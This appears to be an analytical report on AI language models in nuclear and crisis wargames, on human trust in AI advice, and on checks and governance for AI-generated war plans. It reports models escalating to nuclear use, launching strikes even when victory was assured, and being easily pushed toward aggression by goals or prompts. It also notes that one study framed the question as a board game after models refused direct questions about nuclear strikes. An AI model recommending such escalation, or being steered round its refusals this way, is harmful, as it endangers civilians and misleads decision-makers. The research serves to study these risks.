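Researchers can use a game to create something close to a situation that declassified records don't show, in which an undecided leader receives a confident promise of easy victory. So far they have mostly tested language models, which can play hundreds of games in a few hours, and have done less work with the people who might rely on those models.

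Two studies from 2024 used models that are now obsolete. In the first, Rivera and colleagues simulated conflicts among eight nations, all played by the same model. They tested five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In the second, *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 107 national security experts and to players simulated by models. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario significantly altered the models' choices.

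### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran much longer games at King's College London. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash took turns leading two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had far more nuclear warheads, and the other had the larger army. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

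On each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They moved at the same time, picking from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to nuclear war against cities. Each option had a hidden value, such as 80 for a full-scale conventional assault, 450 for a tactical nuclear strike and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

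The side that escalated further on a turn gained territory, and gained more when the gap between the two moves was bigger. A lead of five points won the game outright. Otherwise, whoever was ahead at the end won.

| Model | Games in which it reached the tactical nuclear level | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
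| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

(The win columns leave out games a model played against itself.)

GPT-5.2 changed the most when games had a deadline. Without one, it usually held back while its opponents took territory, and it reached the tactical nuclear level in only 17 per cent of games. With one, it reached that level every time. It won six of its twelve games, all of them with a deadline. If deadlines made no difference and the wins fell at random, this would happen only about 3 per cent of the time. The pattern is therefore probably more than luck, but twelve games is a very small sample.

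One game shows how a prediction of victory can fail. On turn 11 of a 12-turn standoff, Claude led by 3.98 points and judged that it was "close to total victory". GPT-5.2 had earlier not carried out a nuclear threat. Claude took this as a sign of weakening resolve and expected nothing worse than a demonstration blast. Instead, GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won outright. Claude's forecast was reasonable if GPT-5.2 kept behaving as it had, but it didn't allow for the most damaging reply.

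No model chose any of the eight concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The most accommodating move any of them made was to return all forces to their starting positions, which they did 45 times, in about 7 per cent of moves. Nuclear attacks rarely made opponents back down. Opponents reduced their own escalation after only four of the 28 attacks at the tactical level or above.

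The game gave Payne's models little reason to make concessions. A player that chose a milder move than its opponent lost territory. The models could make promises, but the rules provided no way to get a binding settlement, such as a treaty, in return for that loss.

### How often did the models use nuclear weapons?

Published accounts of Payne's games differ on how many involved tactical nuclear use. The paper reports 20 out of 21 games, or 95 per cent, and King's College London's press release, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, repeats that figure. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* gives about 75 per cent.

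The 76 and 95 per cent figures may measure different things. The 21 games had two sides each, or 42 in all. By the rates in Payne's results, 32 of those sides (76 per cent) reached the tactical nuclear level. At least one side reached that level in 95 per cent of games.

Even the 95 per cent figure could somewhat overstate the share of games in which a nuclear weapon went off. It covers every move valued at 450 or more, including two, at 850 and 950, that are threats to attack cities. Payne's appendix mentions three cases in which a state apparently made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

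A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that even the most aggressive model chose the tactical level or higher in at most 11 per cent of its moves. The rate per game is still high because a single such move in a long game is enough for that game to count.

The post mainly criticises the game's accident rule, which gave any nuclear-level move, even an announcement that nuclear weapons were under consideration, a 5 to 15 per cent chance of being accidentally raised one to three steps up the escalation ladder. Accidents never made a move milder. A model that made ten such moves, each with a 10 per cent risk, would have about a 65 per cent chance of at least one accident. Accidents happened 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games.

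Two of the three all-out nuclear wars came from this rule. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and several tactical strikes in the other, and the program turned both into attacks on cities. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. Including accidents was reasonable because real crises can involve them, but these two wars are poor evidence of what GPT-5.2 would choose. No model told its opponent that an escalation had been an accident, although the models were prompted to consider doing so.

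### What the scenarios told the models

Payne attributes GPT-5.2's change in behavior mainly to deadlines, but accepts that the experiment can't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of each scenario. The deadline scenarios also tended to have higher stakes. In one, the models were told that defeat would end their nation's independence and that "all options must be considered".

In another scenario, the models were told that the rival was preparing a massive nuclear attack and that whoever struck first would "likely survive and dominate", which came close to a computed finding that striking first would win. In one game, Gemini chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn. In another, Claude noted that the intelligence it had been given was only moderately reliable and had significant gaps. It began by returning its forces to their starting positions, then built up pressure gradually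 and eventually won.

These games suggest that models can differ in how readily they accept a claim that striking first will work. But the scenario combined a promise of victory with a threat of annihilation, so it can't show which one influenced Gemini. A test would need to separately vary Schelling's two motives, hope of gain and fear of attack.

Other scenarios involved a rising power and a declining one. In every such game, the models reasoned that they should act before their opportunity passed. This is weak evidence for the theory that temporary advantages cause governments to go to war, because the models may have been repeating their instructions. In one game, Claude explained that the scenario "explicitly states this opportunity may not come again".

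Under the scoring rules, every game also had a winner, however much damage the two countries suffered. Nuclear combat reduced each side's forces, but civilian deaths did not lower a side's score. A model could therefore win a game with a plan that fails the low-cost test for a decisive strategy. Newer models have replaced all three that Payne tested, so his results are better evidence about the effects of game design than about what today's models would do.

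### Players that found a way out

League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expected similar escalation but didn't see it at first. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they had AI players run Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states with a long-running border dispute.

| Version of the game | What happened |
|---|---|
| Both sides set their own goals | No war, but some nuclear demonstrations |
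| Red also has new tactical nuclear weapons | No war and no demonstrations |
| Red is told to settle the dispute on its terms | Nuclear use |

Telling Red what it had to achieve led it to attack, whereas giving it better weapons did not. A military that asks an AI to find a way to win gives it a goal much like Red's in the third version.

League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. If half of all such games would end in nuclear war, three peaceful runs in a row would still happen one time in eight. Their game also differed from Payne's in that players wrote their own moves and, in the first two versions, chose their own goals. They say they don't know which difference mattered.

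Researchers have offered competing explanations for the escalation. Payne points mainly to the models themselves and how developers train them to be helpful and harmless. Panda and Reddie suspect the texts that models learn from. Classic works on nuclear strategy are full of threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Far fewer texts discuss how to end a nuclear war or live with defeat. League and Dawson suggest that the goals set by the game may matter more than either the models or the texts they learn from.

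No single explanation fits all the results. In Payne's test of alliance leadership, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities within 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns and never went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. The rules and goals were the same, so the choice of model mattered. But GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in other scenarios, so its training can't be the whole explanation. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one model in one scenario, varying only the goals and whether players pick moves from a list.

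They also warn that repetition can't remove a bias that every copy of a model shares. In one set of their Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever the situation on the map. A thousand runs would have made this look like a robust finding about strategy, but the model was probably repeating what happened in history.

Leo Keay found a different pattern in how simulated wars end. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary published by the British defence institute RUSI, describes his simulations of a war over Taiwan in 2030 and a larger war in 2035 involving the United States, China and Russia. He supplied a language model with doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, and made it weigh escalation against restraint. Over hundreds of runs, decisive victories were rare. The most common endings were stalemates, pauses and bargaining amid severe damage.

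Nuclear weapons usually appeared when one side was about to lose the conventional war in the region, well before its survival was at stake. If this is right, a conventional plan might be most dangerous when it is about to succeed. A simulation that stops when the enemy's army collapses would not show that danger.

Keay's commentary gives no figures, and the material supplied to the model may have influenced the results. Keay says that tabletop exercises and separate political and military analysis led to similar conclusions, which gives the results a little more support. They differ from the results of Payne's games partly because Keay's wars could end in stalemate, while Payne's had to produce a winner.

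### The same question asked five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used single questions instead of a long game. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, including 76 about crises that might escalate. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, had to recommend one of three options: no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. The researchers asked every question five times and shuffled the order of the answers.

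The models recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of their answers about escalation, and making nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

That rate looks very different from 95 per cent of games, but much of the gap could arise because each game involves many decisions. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides made about 32 choices. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear attack, about 48 per cent of games would include at least one. The rest of the gap might come from the scoring, the scenarios or the way each escalation prompted the next. A low rate per answer is therefore only slightly reassuring if a government plans to consult a model at every stage of a long crisis.

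The answers also varied from run to run. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent of them a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An adviser who asked once and got a cautious answer might have got a nuclear threat by asking again. An official who wanted a particular answer could easily keep asking until it appeared.

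The advice also depended on the country. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or attack in about 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine, because some states openly threaten early nuclear use. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was at risk and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike increased the rate of nuclear recommendations by 4 to 8 percentage points in three of the eight models.

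No human experts answered the same questions, so the results can't show whether the models are more or less warlike than people. The fixed list of answers also left out options such as private talks or asking for more information. When the researchers repeated a sample of the questions with "None of the above" added, the models picked it in 19 per cent of their answers on escalation.

### A victory that costs nothing

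*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), a study of language, is the closest test of how models respond to a promise of easy victory. Touchent asked nine models to advise Alpha, a country in the last round of a contest over a resource. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons. Launching them would destroy its rival and win the contest immediately, and nobody could retaliate. According to the prompt, Alpha's leaders expected to win. The prompt contained nothing about civilians or ethics.

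Touchent varied Alpha's position from losing, where it could win only by launching, to far ahead, where it would win without launching. The table gives the share of 30 runs in which each of four models launched, with the prompt in English and then in Japanese.

| Model | Alpha losing | Alpha level with its rival | Alpha already winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90%, then 43% | 0%, then 0% | 0%, then 0% |
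| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97%, then 90% | 93%, then 17% | 40%, then 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100%, then 100% | 100%, then 100% | 53%, then 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100%, then 100% | 100%, then 93% | 100%, then 97% |

GPT-5.2 launched every time in Touchent's English-language games, even when it had already won. It was the most restrained player in Payne's games without deadlines, but the result is consistent with its behaviour under deadlines, because Touchent's models knew they were playing the final round.

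If only gains and losses within the game count, a certain victory without losses is better than any peace in which the rival keeps something. A model that holds back must therefore be giving weight to a drawback that the game left out. Claude Sonnet sometimes named one in its explanations. In the English runs where Alpha was already winning, the model launched an attack in only 1 of the 13 runs in which its reasoning used moral language, but in 11 of the other 17. The model produced its reasoning and its decision together, so the moral language may not have caused the restraint.

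A further test on Claude Sonnet, with Alpha already winning, suggests that the language the model reasons in matters more than the language of the question. Given an English prompt, it launched 93 per cent of the time when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. The rate had been only 40 per cent before the model was told to write out its analysis in English, so asking an AI adviser to think harder doesn't necessarily make it more cautious.

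These results need careful interpretation. The rules guaranteed the victory, so the models had no reason to doubt it. The experiment therefore shows that some models will take a guaranteed win, but not that they would believe a staff officer who promised one. Touchent also presented the problem as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike.

In Chupilkin's earlier experiment, which did use a stated probability, an OpenAI model was more willing to invade when the chance of quick victory was high. The two studies' results are consistent, but neither had human participants.

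### Making models less inclined to escalate

If a different goal or language can change a model's advice this much, users might be able to restrain the model without retraining it. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) looks at simple ways to do this with commercial products. It also warns that some supposed strengths of AI can be weaknesses in a crisis. A model can answer in seconds and without emotion, but leaders often need to slow events down and imagine what the other side fears.

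Simple changes are attractive because a defence ministry could make them itself, even to a commercial product. But if rewriting a model's instructions can make it more cautious, it could also make it more aggressive. In League and Dawson's game, a single goal was enough to make a model more aggressive. An official who wanted a plan for war could remove the cautious instructions, and the leader reading the result might never see the prompt.

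More restraint isn't always safer. In Payne's open-ended games, once GPT-5.2's restraint became predictable, opponents kept taking its territory. An adviser that always recommended restraint could weaken deterrence if a rival knew about it. A useful test would therefore measure how often a model escalates and whether it can distinguish threats it should resist from those it can safely ignore.

### People facing a rival's AI

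Experiments with human players are rarer and much smaller. *Algorithmic Stability* describes two randomised games that CSIS, a Washington think tank, ran in 2023. The 29 players all had at least ten years' experience in national security. They led Green State in a crisis with Purple State, a nuclear-armed rival threatening Green's ally.

CSIS divided the players into two groups and gave them the same information, except about Purple's AI. One group received an intelligence estimate of how far Purple had built AI into its military and government. The other knew that Purple had AI but not how Purple was using it. Purple's moves followed a script that escalated from a dispute at sea to large conventional strikes on Green itself.

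In the first round, the information about Purple's AI had no observable effect on strategy. Both groups combined diplomacy with economic, military and other measures, and neither chose significantly more forceful options than the other. The groups also did not differ significantly in which parts of Purple's forces they wanted to attack or in how they judged the nuclear risk.

One significant difference appeared in the third round, after Purple's large strikes. Players who didn't know how Purple used AI chose stronger conventional responses. They argued that hitting harder would make up for what they didn't know and might end the fighting.

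An experiment with 29 people, about 15 in each group, can easily miss a real effect. It would reliably detect only a very large difference, such as 25 per cent of one group choosing a strong response and 75 per cent of the other. Players also talked in their groups, so one persuasive person could have swayed several answers. False positives are possible too, because six independent comparisons at the usual 5 per cent level would have about a one-in-four chance of producing at least one difference by luck. The third-round result is worth testing again, but it isn't yet a firm finding.

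Players in the games worried about a rival's AI, but none had a plan from their own side's AI that was predicted to win. The finding that AI didn't change strategy therefore can't be extended to leaders who have such a plan.

The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a game in which fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives played the alliance against a Russia run by ChatGPT. The designers made the model weigh Russia's aims against the risks of escalation and produce a single national decision each turn. A game like this gives officers practice against an opponent none of them controls, but with one group of players and no comparison group, it can't show what effect the AI had on their decisions.

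### Do people defer to a machine's advice?

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's advice too much, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject it even when it is good. Horowitz and Kahn tested for both by asking about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from a human or AI adviser. People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to trust it too much. Those with the least experience tended to be slightly averse to AI, and automation bias levelled off among those who knew the most.

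*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment comparing people at the US Military Academy with the general public. The military group judged more accurately when to trust AI and was less prone to automation bias. The paper describes this as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and suggests that training can reduce the bias. The result counts against the claim that soldiers will do whatever a computer recommends.

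But the decision to start a war usually belongs to politicians, who may have had no such training. Judging an AI's war plan is also harder than judging whether it has identified an aircraft correctly, because people can learn from feedback on its identification errors. A president may see only one war plan of a certain kind in a term, and nobody can check it beforehand. If the AI has been reliable on thousands of smaller questions, the president could reasonably trust it more, even though those successes are little evidence that it can forecast a war.

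*AI nuclear integration*, a survey experiment with 113 people, comes closer to that decision. It reports evidence of automation bias in choices about using nuclear weapons, having tested for it in situations that included a rival who was not going to strike first. The sample was small, with fewer than 40 people for each of its three conditions. The experiment also dealt with the danger of being attacked, whereas a winning strategy found by AI offers something to gain by attacking.

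### What nobody has tested

None of these experiments gave experienced officials a plan that an AI predicted would win and then measured whether they became more willing to attack. The best evidence on that question still comes from language models, which, unlike officials, have no voters, soldiers or cities to lose.

Officials might distrust a forecast of 93 per cent because they remember earlier forecasts that failed, or they might welcome it as support for something they already wanted. Decisions for war also usually involve several people, and one sceptical general could stop a plan that an individual player would have approved. Survey experiments on individuals can't measure this group effect.

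Testing models and people separately won't show how leaders with AI advisers would behave in a crisis, because that depends on both the model's advice and how closely leaders follow it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaders acting alone would make a nuclear threat in 5 per cent of crises and an AI adviser would recommend one in 20 per cent. If leaders followed the adviser one-third of the time and otherwise acted as they would have alone, they would make nuclear threats in about 10 per cent of crises. With an adviser that recommended threats in only 2 per cent of crises, the same leaders would make them in about 4 per cent.

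Researchers could run such a test in existing wargames. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, describes wargames in which intelligence officers use AI assistants to help them make decisions. The main difficulty would be finding enough players. A simple experiment would need almost 100 people in each group to reliably detect a rise from 40 to 60 per cent in the share of players who choose to attack. In total, that is nearly seven times as many players as CSIS had.

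## How should a claim of predicted victory be checked, and what could limit its dangers?

Nobody has tested how officials react when an AI predicts that a plan will win, so an adviser who receives such a prediction should assume that the leader may believe it. The adviser can find out what the predicted chance of victory means before passing it on.

### Seven questions about a 90 per cent chance

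In a hypothetical case, an AI search produces a plan to seize a disputed island within ten days, and the staff reports a 90 per cent chance of success. The adviser asks seven questions in order and revises the estimate after each answer.

| Question | What the adviser finds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | The staff's report | 90% |
| What counts as winning? | In 10 runs out of 100, the attacker took the island but lost more troops than the government would accept | 80% |
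| What happens under other plausible assumptions? | The plan does badly if enemy missiles are accurate and enemy reserves arrive early | 68% |
| Could the opponent make its best reply? | The simulated enemy followed a script, and one that can learn does better | 55% |
| How many plans did the program search? | 10,000, so the top score is probably too high | 45% |
| Does a separately built model agree? | The other model gives 35 per cent | 40% |
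| What happens if the plan leaks? | There is a one-in-five chance of a leak, which would cut the chance of success to 15 per cent | 35% |
| What happens after the first battle? | The enemy accepts the loss of the island only six times in ten | 21% |

The definition of winning comes first because the other answers are worth little if the program counted the wrong thing. Here it counted a run as a win if the attacker held the island on day ten, whatever the losses. The remaining 80 per cent depends on the staff's best guesses about enemy missiles and reserves. The average over nine plausible combinations of missiles and reserves is 68 per cent.

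The adviser should ask how much computing power went into searching for an opponent's reply that would defeat this particular plan. A small amount can be enough, as it was to beat the Go program KataGo.

The number of plans matters because of the selection effect. To correct for it, the staff puts a random sample of the 10,000 plans through the same tests, and they average 35 per cent. If half of the variation in scores comes from model error, the chosen plan keeps only half of its 20-point lead:

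35 + 0.5 × (55 − 35) = 45.

If model error accounts for four-fifths of the variation, the answer is 39. Nobody knows how much of the variation model error accounts for in war plans, so the adviser should report both figures.

A second model is useful because the search didn't use it to choose the plan, so the search can't have favoured the plan because of that model's errors. But the two teams need separate data as well as separate software. If both use a map with a ford that doesn't exist, their models will agree and both be wrong. The adviser has no reason to trust one model over the other, so takes the midpoint of their estimates, 40 per cent.

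The test of the enemy's best reply let it respond only once the attack had begun, whereas a leak would let it prepare beforehand, for example by mining the harbour. If there is a 20 per cent chance of a leak, and a leak lowers the chance of success from 40 to 15 per cent, the overall chance of success is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 15, or 35 per cent. Multiplying that by the 60 per cent chance that the enemy accepts the loss gives a 21 per cent chance that the attack succeeds and the enemy accepts the result.

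In the earlier bargaining example, state A needed more than a 65 per cent chance of winning to prefer war. By that standard, the island plan stops being attractive at the third question.

The final 21 per cent is no more precise than the 90 was, because each step adds another judgement. The answers can also raise an estimate, such as when the staff has overrated the enemy's missiles. An adviser who always chose the most pessimistic assumption could talk a government out of defending itself. It is probably more useful to tell the leader which conditions would make the plan fail, and which of them intelligence officers can check.

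The seven questions protect a government from false confidence, but they would also make it more confident in a plan that works. A plan that still scores 85 per cent after all seven would therefore be a greater danger to peace than one that does not.

### Plans that do tolerably well under many assumptions

Exploratory analysis tests assumptions much more widely. The analyst runs a model under many combinations of them and looks for plans that do tolerably well in most, instead of the plan that does best under the staff's preferred set. Davis and Bracken (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for Wargaming and Modeling*, discuss decision aids that draw on this kind of analysis, as well as theory, history and earlier wargames. Davis also co-wrote the 1991 paper that called the Pentagon's combat modelling a base of sand.

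In the island example, the staff could compare the bold plan with a slower one that lands fewer troops at first and keeps a large reserve. Each cell gives the bold plan's chance of success, then the slower plan's.

| Enemy missiles | Enemy reserves arrive late | Reserves arrive when expected | Reserves arrive early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than expected | 92%, 72% | 86%, 71% | 68%, 68% |
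| As accurate as expected | 88%, 71% | 80%, 70% | 50%, 64% |
| More accurate than expected | 70%, 68% | 54%, 64% | 24%, 55% |

A search that used only the staff's best guesses, shown in the middle cell, would choose the bold plan by 80 to 70. The two plans have almost the same average, 68 and 67, but the slower plan reaches 60 per cent in eight of the nine cases and the bold plan in only six. At worst, the bold plan does 31 points worse than the slower one, while the slower plan does at most 20 points worse than the bold one.

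A check needs to change the assumptions together, because two changes that have little effect separately can be disastrous in combination, as happened in the reconstruction of 73 Easting.

The number of cases grows quickly. Ten uncertain inputs with three values each make 59,049 combinations, and at 1,000 runs per combination, testing one plan takes about 59 million simulated battles. Analysts therefore tend to explore the combinations with simple, fast models and use detailed models to examine the cases that matter. RAND researchers developed a related method, robust decision making, largely for civilian problems such as water supply. It uses an algorithm to search the results for combinations in which a plan fails.

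The assumptions should also include the enemy's beliefs. Davis and Bracken want AI to help players understand how adversaries who are uncertain or mistaken about a conflict see it. The island's defender might recognise a limited landing as limited, or mistake it for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. The same landing could therefore lead to a protest or to a nuclear war. Davis and Bracken also think that such models should allow for both catastrophes that nobody wins and wars with real winners. This is sensible, because assuming either outcome would settle in advance whether the war could be won.

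Exploratory analysis covers only the uncertainties that someone thought to include. Giving nine cases equal weight is also an assumption, and the worst case may be the most likely. A search that optimises for good results across every case can still exploit an error that all the cases share, such as treating refuelling as instant.

### Measures that a rival could see, and measures it couldn't

No single measure deals with all four routes to war: a real advantage, false confidence, a rival's fear, and an advantage that is about to disappear.

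| Measure | Route to war it addresses | Could a rival verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Survivable nuclear forces | A real advantage in striking first, and the rival's fear of one | Partly, since it can count many weapons but shouldn't be able to locate them all |
| Longer warning time | Surprise attack, and fear of it | Mostly, when it depends on where troops, ships and aircraft are |
| Crisis communication | Fear after an accident or false alarm | It can test the line, but not whether a message is true |
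| Independent review of plans | False confidence | No |
| Human control over nuclear use | A launch that no person decided on | Hardly, because the software and procedures are secret |

Survivable forces are the most dependable of these because they work even against an attacker whose calculations are excellent. But new submarines take years to build, and a rival that sees them under construction may attack before they are ready. Nuclear forces also do less to prevent a small conventional war, such as the one over the island, because the threat to use them may not be believable.

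Warning time matters more there. If the attacker keeps its landing ships in a distant port, satellites can see it preparing for three weeks before it attacks. A defender that can reinforce the island in two weeks then has time to respond, so the plan loses its surprise. The Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency, requires 42 days' notice of exercises with at least 9,000 troops. Ukraine used the agreement in February 2022 to ask Russia to explain its build-up, and Russia didn't answer. Warning gave Ukraine and its allies time to prepare, but it didn't change the Russian government's belief that it could win.

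The United States and China have made some progress on crisis communication. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to create a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reports that the two militaries had yet to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, which was promised "as soon as possible". 央视新闻's *世界周刊丨中美AI "拐点"？* (2026), a programme from China's state broadcaster CCTV, quotes former Australian prime minister Kevin Rudd as saying he understood the AI channel was already operating.

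Such a channel would help if a software fault sent a drone across a border. One government could quickly tell the other that nobody had ordered the crossing. But a government can't use a phone line to prove that it has no secret plan, because one preparing a surprise attack would send the same reassuring message.

### Review inside the government

To guard against false confidence, a plan needs a reviewer who had no part in making it. In September 2026 CNN reported that US forces had been preparing to board a merchant ship because an intelligence report said it carried nuclear material. According to 央视新闻's account of the story, an officer checked again just before the operation and found that an analyst had written the report with help from a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. This is a second-hand account of one error that was caught, so it can't show how many errors get through.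 A ship's cargo is also far easier to check than a forecast of war.

A team reviewing war plans would need its own combat model and access to the relevant secrets. It would also need the full record of the search, including the settings and the rejected plans, because a restriction like the ones in Millennium Challenge might appear nowhere else. Finally, the team would need some protection from officials disappointed by its findings, which the Net Evaluation Subcommittee lacked.

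The usual argument against adding reviewers is secrecy, and the likely harm from leaks can be estimated. Suppose each extra person who sees the island plan has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking it. Twenty reviewers would add about an 18 per cent chance of a leak. Since a leak cuts the plan's chance of success from 40 per cent to 15, the review would lower that chance by about 4.5 percentage points on average. That loss is small compared with the benefit of learning that the reported 90 per cent was wrong by 50 points or more.

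American rules on testing military AI are stricter about weapons than about advice. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons and senior approval for many of them. A program that drafts a campaign plan isn't a weapon, so it falls outside those requirements. A separate instruction on simulations, 5000.61, sets out three steps: verification that a model does what its designers specified, validation that it represents the real world well enough for a particular use, and accreditation, an official's decision to accept it for that use. They fit the problem better, but validation is hardest for the models that matter here, because nobody can compare a simulated war with one that hasn't happened. An official might also accredit a model for comparing two plans without considering what happens when a search uses it to compare 10,000.

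There is political pressure to move quickly. Early in 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a strategy for "AI-first" forces and promised to remove bureaucratic barriers. Such pressure could make reviews shorter or more superficial even if the written rules stayed the same.

### Promises of human control

Governments have said much more about keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use them, and that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Their statement included no way to check compliance. A US law passed the following month made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

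Presidents Trump and Xi seem to have gone further at Shenzhen in November 2026, though the public description comes from the American side. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent first says the agreement involves humans in "any military decisions", but later says it covers only major operations. The difference matters because armed forces make thousands of minor decisions a day. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government had explained how the agreement would work. Either version would allow a president to approve an AI's plan for a surprise attack.

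At Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". This addresses the danger of a computed victory more directly, because it rejects any prediction that a nuclear war can be won. But the three leaders announced no arms-control commitments and gave no date for the talks they promised on nuclear risks, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026). A government could also accept the statement about nuclear war and still be confident of winning a conventional one.

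At the United Nations, the nuclear powers have resisted similar wording. In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The resolution doesn't bind states. In the committee vote, 118 states voted in favour, 9 voted against and 44 abstained, according to the United Nations record. The United States, Russia, Britain and France were among the nine. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that no nuclear-weapon state supported the resolution.

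A country can oppose the resolution without supporting automated launch. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that American diplomats opposed a companion resolution on military AI because they feared "centralized control over a critical technology". Washington has been willing to accept human control in talks with Beijing while rejecting a UN process that might lead to wider regulation.

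That process has moved slowly. UN members held their first informal exchange on military AI in Geneva in June 2026 (Klare, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, 2026). Separate talks on autonomous weapons ended in November with an agreement that left open whether any future rules would be binding, after opposition from the United States and Russia (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). On 4 December the 75 states that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control of all such weapons, but the nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference (WSB, *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, 2026).

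On 30 November 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed that the G20 countries agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI in general during Britain's presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists its four guardrails: people can tell when AI goes wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and incidents, independent experts check how developers manage those risks, and AI serves the public good and stays out of the wrong hands. None of them mentions war plans or nuclear weapons. A planning program that did exactly what officers asked could satisfy the first guardrail and still produce a false forecast. Outside checks on developers could help a little if they tested whether commercial models give overconfident answers about war, but they wouldn't cover a military's secret combat models.

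### The person who makes the decision

*Computer Says, “War”*, by Erskine and Miller, describes two ways AI could enter decisions to use force: automated self-defence, where a machine responds to an apparent attack, and decision support, where it informs the people who decide. Promises of human control deal mainly with automated responses, but a computed victory reaches leaders as decision support. The paper also warns of a widespread tendency to see AI systems as increasingly human, which could lead an official to treat a program's output as the opinion of an experienced colleague.

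Supporters of AI advice argue that people make poor judgements in a crisis and that software could correct some of their mistakes. Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, accepts this in theory but expects the opposite in practice. He argues that people will probably keep the final say over nuclear weapons, while AI influences which problems they notice, which options they see and how much time they think they have. He cites reports on Lavender, an Israeli system that generated lists of targets in Gaza. Six unnamed intelligence officers said that human checks sometimes took as little as 20 seconds, though their account remains largely unverified.

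Deciding whether to start a war usually takes longer and involves more people than choosing bombing targets under pressure. The extra people help only if they judge independently. If three officials each have an independent 50 per cent chance of spotting a false forecast, all three will miss it one time in eight. If they all rely on the same AI summary, and either all notice its error or all miss it, they will miss it half the time. A government could reduce this risk by using a separate AI to look for flaws in the plan, and by asking at least one official to judge the plan before seeing the predicted odds, though neither step would stop a leader who wanted the war anyway.

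Rivals also can't see whether a state is limiting how it uses planning software. A treaty might ban searches for first-strike plans, but inspectors would find the same computers and simulations whether or not a country complied. The ban would hurt defenders too, because a state has to simulate attacks on itself to find its weaknesses.

This objection is convincing against arms control for planning tools, but it doesn't apply to the seven questions or to independent review. A government that starts a war on a false forecast suffers the consequences itself, so it has reason to check its own plans whether or not its rival does. But checks that the rival can't see won't reassure it. To calm a neighbour that fears a surprise landing, a government would do better to move its landing ships to a distant port than to publish rules for its software.
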